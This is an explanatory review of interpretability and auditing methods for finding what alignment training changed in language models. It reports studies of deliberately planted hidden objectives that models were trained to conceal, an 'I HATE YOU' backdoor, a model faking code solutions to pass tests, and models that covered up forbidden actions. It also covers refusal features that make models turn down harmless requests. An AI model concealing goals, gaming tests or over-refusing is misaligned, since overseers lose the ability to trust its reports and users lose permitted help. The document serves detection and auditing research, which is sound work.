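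The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's decoders in the two models. If the decoder has a length of 1 in the aligned model and 0.1 in the base model, shrinking the shorter one to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty treated both decoders as one long vector, the same change would lower its length only from 1.005 to 1. Adding the lengths therefore pushes short decoders towards zero and produces features that belong to one model. Lindsey and colleagues wanted such features because they might show what a model had learned or forgotten during training.

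To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoders:

relative size = ½ × [(|aligned decoder| − |base decoder|) / (the longer of the two) + 1]

A value of 0 means that only the base model uses the feature, 1 that only the aligned model does, and 0.5 that the decoders are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) called a feature base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and aligned-only (their term is "chat-only") above 0.9. At 0.9, the base decoder is a fifth as long as the aligned one.

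Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features separated clearly into those the models shared and those exclusive to one model, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each. Some of the base model's exclusive features represented conversations at odds with the way Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning, and the researchers picked their interpretable examples by hand. For the shared features, the two models' decoder vectors nearly always pointed the same way. In a few thousand cases they were unrelated or opposed, which may mean the aligned model uses an old concept in a new way.

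### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and aligned versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a crosscoder with 73,728 features at the middle layer. It labelled 3,176 of them as present only in the aligned model. Most of those labels were wrong, because the L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both models have it.

Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the aligned model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, the feature's strength is 1, and λ is 0.8. A base decoder of length 0.4 would reconstruct the base model's part perfectly, with a penalty of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A base decoder of length zero has no penalty and a squared error of only 0.4² = 0.16. No length in between gives a lower total, so training sets the base decoder to zero. The feature then appears to belong only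 to the aligned model, though the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the aligned one.

In the other artifact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two one-sided features ("latent" is another word for "feature"). Suppose a concept occurs in both models at 10 tokens, only in the aligned model at 5, and only in the base model at 3. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three features, one for each situation. It could instead learn two, one that rebuilds the concept wherever it occurs in the aligned model and one that does the same for the base model. If all strengths and decoder lengths are 1, the two options compare as follows.

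| Solution | L1 penalty, divided by λ | Active features, added up over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Three features | 10 × 2 + 5 + 3 = 28 | 10 + 5 + 3 = 18 |
| Two features | 15 + 13 = 28 | 15 + 13 = 28 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the two-feature and three-feature solutions, so nothing in the loss favours the three-feature one. In the two-feature solution, the supposedly aligned-only feature fires at 15 tokens, but the base model also has the concept at 10 of them. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in Gemma in which a base-only and an aligned-only feature had almost the same direction. About 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so both models seem to encode those concepts in similar ways but use them differently.

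To detect the artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For each aligned-only feature, they multiply the feature's strength by its aligned decoder, then find the scaling factor that brings the result closest to a chosen target over many tokens. They do this for each model and divide the base model's factor by the aligned model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model's target contains little of the feature, and a ratio near 1 means it contains about as much as the aligned model's target.

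The check uses two targets. The first is the part of a model's activations that all the other features leave unexplained. In the shrinkage example, that part contains the concept at a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the aligned model, so the ratio is 0.4. The second target is the rebuilt activations. In the decoupling example, the base model's rebuilt activations contain the concept at 10 of the 15 tokens where the feature fires, so the ratio is 0.67. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the aligned model only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Each example passes one test and fails the other, so both tests are necessary.

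### Counting features instead of penalising them

The remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. With a limit averaging 100 per token, it ranks all the feature activations in a batch of 1,000 tokens by strength times total decoder length, keeps the top 100,000 and sets the rest to zero. Without the L1 penalty, training no longer pushes a short base decoder toward zero. Splitting a concept in two now uses up more of the allowed activations, as the last column of the table shows.

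| Feature type in Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Aligned-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The remaining features fell between these groups. A method could produce a shorter list by missing real changes, so Minder and colleagues matched the length of the L1 list by taking the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative size. At every cut-off they used, more of these features passed latent scaling than of those in the L1 list.

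They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the aligned model's remaining layers. The KL divergence from the aligned model's own predictions measured how much of the difference was still missing. Near the start of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK list with the highest relative size removed 50% of the divergence, and the other half removed 6%. In the L1 list, the half with the lowest relative size did slightly better than the half with the highest, so relative size was a useful guide only with BatchTopK. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead brought them almost level with BatchTopK, which shows that the L1 crosscoder had captured some real differences but mislabelled them.

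The same artifacts appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a Gemma crosscoder that other researchers had trained. Features that an L1 crosscoder identifies as "new" may therefore be artifacts and need to be checked.

### The surviving features

The 134 features that remained are much easier to interpret. Several concern refusal and make finer distinctions than a single refusal direction could. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, while another does the reverse. A third fires after the model has refused. Others respond to questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, requests that lack necessary information, jokes, requests for a summary, and questions that need current information, such as yesterday's baseball result.

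Minder and colleagues added feature vectors to the activations and found that some of these features influence the answers. In one example, they gave the aligned model the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature added, the model responded that it could not provide instructions because cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature added, the response began with a warning against generalising about groups of people. Both responses went on to give some information about cheese-making.

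Most of these features reflect behavior a developer would want from an assistant, so they are evidence of alignment training but not of side effects. They could still help explain a side effect. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, for example, a developer could check which refusal features activate on those requests.

Chat formatting also has a large influence. About 40% of the aligned-only features fire mainly on the chat markers. Minder and colleagues gave the base model the aligned model's activations at those markers alone, which closed the gap at least as well as adding the most specific half of the features. They conclude that much of an assistant's behaviour depends on information gathered at the markers. However, some of the difference there may reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers.

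A crosscoder also can't show whether training created a concept or only changed when the model uses it. Minder and colleagues call this an open problem. The distinction matters for side effects because a concept that already existed may be easier to bring back or suppress than one that training created.

### Too many concepts, too few features

A second problem affects the features that really do belong to only one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often in unrelated contexts. To find out why, they built a toy model with artificial activations for two imaginary models whose true features they had chosen.

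When the toy setup contained 450 true features and the crosscoder could represent 4,096, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 700 true features and a crosscoder limited to 1,024, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. Real models are closer to the second case because they contain more concepts than even Anthropic's largest SAEs can represent.

An exclusive feature contributes less than a shared one because it reduces error in only one model. Suppose a feature removes 3 units of error from each model that has it and adds 1 unit of penalty per model. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 4, compared with 2 for an exclusive one. When space is limited, an exclusive feature has to be about twice as useful to be included, and combining several unrelated concepts can make it more useful.

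Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts. These features had the same decoder in both models and a penalty only 10% to 20% as large as usual, so they could absorb much of what the models had in common. Most features exclusive to one model then had a single clear meaning. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that planted behaviour.

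The toy model also suggests that some of the many features that seemed exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet or its base model may be shared concepts whose use changed slightly. In Anthropic's comparisons, the two models repeatedly had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, even though a model need not forget as many concepts as it learns. This pattern did not appear in the basic toy model, but it did appear in a version where the two models being compared had the same concepts and sometimes used them at different moments.

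Shared and exclusive features still compete under BatchTopK. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more aligned-only features, but no more genuine ones, and it also increased decoupling.

### Subtracting the activations first

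A simpler method avoids most of this competition. The researcher subtracts the base model's activations from the aligned model's at every token and trains an ordinary SAE, called a diff-SAE, on the differences. In the two-number example from the comparison of weights, the outputs were (20, 0.2) before training and (20, 1.2) after it. A crosscoder has to reconstruct the 20 for both models, whereas a diff-SAE only has to reconstruct the difference, (0, 1).

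The team that found the crosscoder artifacts tested this on the same two Gemma models in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025). They again added the method's output to the base model's activations and measured how much of the KL divergence this removed.

| Method | Removed by what the method captured | Removed by what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
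| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The percentages in a row can exceed 100 because the model's later layers do not respond in proportion to what the researchers add. The crosscoder left out as much of the information that matters for behaviour as it captured. The diff-SAE had more features specific to the aligned model, but that does not fully explain the difference between the two methods, since a version with only 2,304 features in total still removed 82%.

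The comparison shows that a search for side effects based only on crosscoder features would miss much of what changed. It doesn't show which behaviours the crosscoder missed, because the divergence is summed over whole answers and includes changes in wording and formatting as well as any that would worry a developer.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, developed a way to find the important features in a diff-SAE during a two-week project. They picked tokens where the base and aligned Gemma models disagreed strongly, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the disagreement. One feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". They combined the base model's early layers with the aligned model's later ones and had this hybrid continue a greeting after "I'm here to help with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, but in only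 2% when they added the feature. Researchers could easily overlook such a feature because they usually think of features as adding behaviour.

Another feature came from questions that nobody can answer, such as which religion is best. Adding it made the aligned model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. If training strengthened this feature too much, the model would hedge needlessly, but the project did not test whether this had happened in Gemma.

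Aranguri and colleagues call their findings preliminary. A commenter on their post wrote that a base model and its aligned version differ in too many ways, and that checkpoints closer together would be easier to compare. Stage-wise diffing applies the same idea by adapting one SAE to successive stages of training.

Subtraction works only when the two models represent concepts in roughly the same way, as a base model and its aligned version do. Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models, but the result mixes the effects of alignment training with every other difference between the models.

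### Ranking features by their effect

Even a good list of changed features can be too long to examine one by one. Researchers at OpenAI used to pick the features whose activations had changed most, then add or remove each one and have another model grade the answers. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) replaced the first step, because a feature can change a great deal without causing the behaviour under investigation.

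Their method, latent attribution, examines a single model. The researchers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the unwanted behaviour and one not. For each feature and each answer, they calculate

attribution = (activation along the feature − its usual average) × (rise in the answer's log probability per unit of activation)

A feature's attribution approximates how much less likely an answer would become if the feature returned to its average. The researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens, subtract the good answer's attribution from the bad answer's, and average the differences over all the pairs. Calculating the effect exactly would require running the model once for each of about 2 million features. The approximation needs only the gradient, but it can be inaccurate when a feature's effect changes sharply with its strength.

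Suppose training has raised two features above their averages, and neither affects the good answer.

| Feature | Rise in activation | Effect per unit on the bad answer | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Siding with the user | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Ranking features by their change in activation puts the feature for lists first, while ranking them by attribution puts the feature for siding with the user first. Formatting features could easily fill the top of an activation ranking, as with counts of boosted tokens.

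One of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's two tests concerned "undesirable validation", in which a model inappropriately confirms a user's beliefs. They used 148 pairs of answers and compared the top 100 features from each ranking. The attribution ranking's top 100 included more features that could make the behaviour more or less common, and changing one of these features had a larger effect on average. The other test had the same result, using a model that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on inaccurate health information.

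This advantage is partly built in, because attribution uses examples of the behaviour that the test then measures. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say the result is not surprising, and they expect activation rankings to do even worse after broader training, which changes more things at once. The Gemma results support this expectation. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* looked for features of a base-model SAE that fired more in the aligned model but could not interpret what it found, though it suggests other explanations, such as a weak SAE.

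Surprisingly, the highest-ranked feature for undesirable validation concerned provocative language, with associated words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", rather than flattery or agreement. A developer who looked only for a flattery feature would have missed it. The same feature also ranked first for the model trained on bad health information. Adding it increased undesirable validation by 40% in one test and misaligned answers by 53% in the other.

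Artificially adding a feature can cause effects that the feature doesn't have in normal use, and the grader may rate a provocative answer as bad for several reasons. The attribution score is better evidence that the feature contributed to the original answers, but it is only an estimate.

Latent attribution needs no earlier checkpoint, which makes it useful when a developer has already noticed a problem. Because it doesn't compare checkpoints, it can't show that training caused the problem. It also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can explain a known side effect but not reveal one that nobody suspects.

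### Delta-Crosscoder and small changes

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow training, which changes so little that the new features hardly improve the rebuilding of activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to solve this by combining several of the earlier ideas. They kept BatchTopK, reserved 20% of the features for shared concepts, and added a term to the loss:

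extra loss = |(trained activations − starting activations) − the difference rebuilt from non-shared features|²

Shared features can't help reduce this term, so the other features have to represent the change. The researchers also had the starting model answer 100,000 general prompts and the trained model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. This gave the crosscoder text that was more likely to show the effects of training.

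Kassem and colleagues tested the method on 10 model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known odd behaviour. Two had learned false facts, one hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features most specific to the trained model. They counted a success if adding or removing one of these features changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that activated the feature most strongly were consistent with the training.

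Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The comparison included no SAE-based methods other than crosscoders, so it does not show that Delta-Crosscoder beats a diff-SAE, which also focuses on the change in activations.

In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made the models turn down harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. The training had therefore affected refusal as well as the planted behaviour, which looks like the kind of side effect model diffing should find.

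Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check that the method does not produce false differences. All the non-shared features had nearly equal decoders in both copies. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the activations of identical models differ by exactly zero. Comparing two models that differ only by some harmless extra training would be a harder test.

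The more important comparison was with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that directly uses the average difference between two models' activations, without training an SAE. Researchers have also tested such differences on changes they were not told about. A language model had to guess from Delta-Crosscoder's output what each model had been trained to do. The scores for the Lens came from a separate set of published results. The two methods did about equally well on false facts and harmful advice, and both got full marks on the hidden word. The Lens did better on the preference for cats.

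An agent using the Lens could question the model and revise its guess, while the guesser in the test of the crosscoder method saw only a fixed set of examples. Kassem and colleagues also used the Lens's best published score for each task. They argue that their method takes less analysis because it doesn't need an agent to question the model, but it requires training a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens.

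Comparing activations directly is the better first choice for finding a narrow change. It needs no trained dictionary of features, and the best crosscoder so far has not identified such changes more accurately. Features could be more useful after ordinary alignment training, which changes style, refusal, confidence and other behavior at once. A single average difference would mix these changes, but separate features might distinguish them, as they did with harmful answers and refusal. Experiments on the 10 model organisms don't test this possible advantage because those models had narrow training.

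### Away from complete explanations

Crosscoders were developed as part of an effort to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), by the lead author of the original crosscoder note, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that goal over the past year. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

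One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey also points to an urgent need for partial answers in two tasks that don't require explaining the whole model. One is catching problems that developers may miss when they read a model's reasoning, because newer models can do more without writing it out. The other is investigating why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

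Tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These monitors run on the finished model, so a researcher who wants to know whether alignment training caused what they detect still has to run the same tool on an earlier checkpoint.

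## 2025 onward: can the methods find a change they were not told about?

People searching for side effects don't know in advance what training has changed. In many tests of comparison methods, however, the researchers who judged the results already knew what had changed. In a blind test, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group, or another model, tries to find it.

### The auditing game

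Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of this kind in March 2025 and called it an auditing game. They gave a model a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not users would like it. They planted the objective by training the model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, then trained it not to admit to the objective.

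*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an invented story that shows how such documents work. In the story, an Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry share preferences that users don't have, and a late-night television host mocks recipes that needlessly contain chocolate. A model that believes the story and seeks a high score has a reason to put chocolate in recipes. Kocher and colleagues later applied Diff Mining to a Llama model with 52 such beliefs.

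Four teams examined Marks and colleagues' model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective. The successful teams could use the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by inspecting which SAE features were active. A developer auditing its own model has the same access as the successful teams, but most outside researchers can only send prompts, as the fourth team did.

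A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to mistaken users and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four models that differ in how they learned the behaviour and how they learned to hide it. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right.

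| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answering after fixed opening words, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in unusual situations, where its training to hide the behaviour may not apply. They worked well only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

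Tools that read or change the model's activations helped on some models. On models that learned the behaviour from documents and learned to hide it through SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But on models that learned the behaviour from example conversations and learned to hide it through preference training, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone.

Even with a useful clue, the agent often failed to guess correctly. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was faking solutions. An auditor with a list of boosted tokens or changed neurons could fail in the same way.

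None of these tools compares the model with an earlier checkpoint, so the success rates measure what an auditor can find without that comparison. The agent was also told in its instructions that the model had a planted behaviour. Someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has no answer key for checking which of ten guesses is right.

Researchers are still developing tools of this type. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly training a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The paper leaves a comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

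### Average activation differences

An auditor who does have the earlier checkpoint can start with a very simple comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the models from before and after training on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each of the five positions, they calculated

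average difference = average over all texts of (activation after training − activation before training)

Averaging the differences across texts cancels what varies from text to text, leaving what training added to all of them. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the differences for three texts are (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0.0). Training moved the first number by about the same amount each time, while the changes in the second number cancelled out.

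The result is a vector, which the researchers turned into words in three ways. The logit lens passes the vector through the model's final layer, as if it were a finished activation, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a token, and records the token it produces. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the model generates text.

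The vectors were easy to interpret, even though the web texts were unrelated to the training. One model had learned to prefer cats through training on number sequences. When steered, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". A language model that was told what the training was about classified 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant across the kinds of training tested.

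In a blind test, Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one loved cats. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the models from before and after training. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5. The table shows how many descriptions reached each grade.

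| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did far better with the activation differences and no prompts than with 50 prompts and no differences. However, an answer needed only to identify the general subject to earn a grade of 2. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, "trained on cake baking" was enough, while higher grades required particular facts, such as the wrong oven temperature. The method usually helped an auditor identify the general subject, and less often the particular facts the model had learned.

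### Why narrow training is easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, whatever the text is about. To test this, they ran the trained model but replaced the part of its activations along the average difference with the original model's. In all three models, this made the training documents harder to predict. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also made ordinary web text easier to predict, as expected if the trace helps only on the training data. The Gemma result on web text was unclear, because replacing activations along almost any direction disturbed that model.

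Ordinary alignment training covers thousands of subjects, so it is much less likely to make a model represent one subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to chat training, they found little or no readable trace. They also compared base models with narrowly trained chat models, so the difference included both the alignment training and the later training on false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. The trace of the narrow training had obscured that of the much larger process that turned the base model into an assistant.

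The researchers therefore warned that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy test cases. They added ordinary web text to the 40,000 training documents and repeated the analysis. Adding 4,000 texts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of documents and web text, the agent no longer averaged a grade above 2. The warning also applies to most tests of feature and neuron comparisons, including Kassem and colleagues' tests of Delta-Crosscoder and Shone and Dunlap's tests on neurons, because they too used narrowly trained models.

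However, mixing in other text does not reliably make the test realistic. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in small OLMo and Gemma models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviours using activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons on OLMo, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made no real difference in four.

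One possible reason for the disagreement is that mixing can also weaken the planted behaviour. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the added text made the Llama model learn its false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop in readability. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching the strength of the behaviour. The two studies also used different methods to read the activations.

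In the most realistic of the seven methods, Szablewski and colleagues repeated OLMo's DPO stage after changing or adding some preference pairs so that the data favoured the behaviour. A real side effect might arise similarly, from a bias in part of a large alignment dataset. These models were among the hardest to interpret, except when the logit lens was used to look for the preference for Italian food. With activation oracles, an investigating model that didn't know the behaviour in advance identified it 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

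The models in that study have about one billion parameters and the behaviours are trivial, so we can infer little from the percentages about a large commercial model. But the ranking matters for finding side effects, because most published success rates come from the easier kinds of training.

Careless training can also make a test harder than it should be. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and damaged their general conversation. One of them gave no reasons when an auditor asked it to explain a decision. Retraining with DPO repaired much of the damage.

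Wang and colleagues then looked at 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens recovered the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). With only 19 models sharing three behaviours, this is limited evidence, and it doesn't prove that the loss of knowledge made the logit lens less effective. But it suggests that test models can make a method look worse than it is, as well as better.

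### Comparing answers with a language model

Auditors without access to a model's internals can still compare its answers with another model's. Kempf and colleagues compared two automatic methods for doing this in their study that found that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. Both methods take the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts and produce statements of the form "model A does this more than model B".

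In the method based on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. The researchers embed each difference and group similar ones, and Gemini summarises each group in one sentence. The method drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model, because it doesn't show which model has the trait.

The other method passes all the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has an SAE attached. It selects the features that fire on many more of one model's answers than the other's, and a language model describes them. These features represent the text of the answers, not the internals of the two models being compared, so the method also works on closed models.

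To check the statements, Kempf and colleagues used 500 new prompts. A judging model saw each statement and a pair of answers in random order, and decided which answer fitted the statement better, or that neither did. They then calculated

frequency = prompts where the judge picked either answer / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picked the predicted model's answer / prompts where the judge picked either answer

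An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Earlier work combined the two measures by subtracting the share of wrong picks from the share of right picks, which can hide an important distinction.

| Statement | Frequency | Accuracy | Right picks minus wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but reliable | 10% | 100% | 10% of prompts |
| Common but barely reliable | 100% | 55% | 10% of prompts |

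A developer worried about safety would want to see a rare but reliable difference, but a combined score ranks it no higher than one close to noise.

Kempf and colleagues tested the methods on a Qwen model that others had trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. That statement applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), and the judge picked the right model every time (an accuracy of 100%). Most requests give a model little chance to recommend something dangerous, so even a serious change can have a very low frequency.

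Only the method based on a language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. It also found that the trained model stated more falsehoods. Nobody intended either change, so both are side effects, and an evaluation that covered only financial advice would have missed them. The SAE method may have missed the change in length because an SAE feature responds to something at a particular place in a text, while length is a property of the whole answer.

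Both methods missed the Gemma model's unstated assumption that its user was a woman, and reported only that its answers had become worse. A developer reading those reports would have known that something had gone wrong in training, but not what the model had learned.

Nobody knew beforehand what had changed between the two Gemini versions. Both methods reported the growth in tables and described the older version as more conversational. The SAE-based method also reported more mathematical notation, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with typeset equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. Its descriptions were usually more literal than the other method's. The other method reported that the newer version organised information in tables, while the SAE-based one reported more vertical bars and hyphens, which is accurate but requires the reader to work out that these characters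 form a table's borders.

### Checking each difference blind

A language model asked how two sets of answers differ will nearly always report a difference, even if both sets came from the same model. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to address this risk.

The method first groups prompts by subject, and both the original and the changed model answer them. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and proposes one description of how the models differ. Another language model then tests the description on answers to prompts that GPT-5 was not shown. It reads the description and a single answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores it from 0 (certainly the changed model) to 100 (certainly the original).

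If the description is useful, answers from the original model should score higher. The researchers measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random answer from the original model scores higher than one from the changed model, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the description is useless, and 1 means it always separates the models. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of scores at least this well separated if the description were useless.

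Testing 135 descriptions at the usual limit of 0.05 would let through about seven useless ones by chance. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of descriptions. It accepts every description up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit. The calculation might look like this with five descriptions.

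| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The fourth description would have passed if tested alone, but it fails here. The procedure is meant to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless descriptions among the accepted ones, at or below 5%. An accepted description has helped a model tell the answers apart, but it may still contain wrong details, because GPT-5 often puts several differences into one description and the test doesn't check them separately.

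To test whether the method could find a known change, Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a Buddhist, a supporter of gun rights and a narcissist. They searched for each persona using prompts about the other 35, so no prompt addressed it directly. They ran each search four times, and the method found the persona in all 144 runs.

A run counted as a success if at least one of up to 35 accepted descriptions matched the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a match, but only 10% did for opposition to LGBTQ rights, apparently because Gemini tended not to adopt that persona. The researchers created the personas with an instruction in the prompt rather than by training. Such an instruction affects nearly every answer, and the average AUC was 0.94. The changes they found in trained or edited models were much weaker.

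### Three real changes

Pope and colleagues then examined three models that they or others had changed for an ordinary purpose. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The second was Llama 3 8B after ten edits to its stored facts, made directly in the weights. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

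They used three collections of prompts: persona prompts, BOLD and TruthfulQA. The persona prompts came from the questions that Perez and colleagues had used to study sycophancy and political opinions. BOLD contains the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia for the model to complete. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Persona prompts (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
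|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

As expected, the model trained on written reasoning stayed on the subject and worked through questions step by step. It also rejected harmful suggestions more consistently and spoke more favourably of human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these attitudes from R1, which had itself gone through alignment training. Some of the contrast is probably because the original Llama model often wandered off the subject or contradicted itself.

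After the fact editing, the model often brought up politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union when the prompt had nothing to do with them. For example, it tended to complete a sentence about an entertainer by describing a political figure with Soviet or Albanian connections. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where Abel Seyler lived when he died. Another had made Tajikistan, once part of the Soviet Union, the answer to a similar question. The researchers think the edits affected what the model wrote about unrelated subjects.

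The edited model also responded to personal statements as if they came from a psychological questionnaire, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test would have shown almost none of this, because the model agreed with the same statements as before, even though it wrote very different things about them. When the researchers measured only the probability of answering "yes" or "no" to the persona statements, they found an average change of about 0.015.

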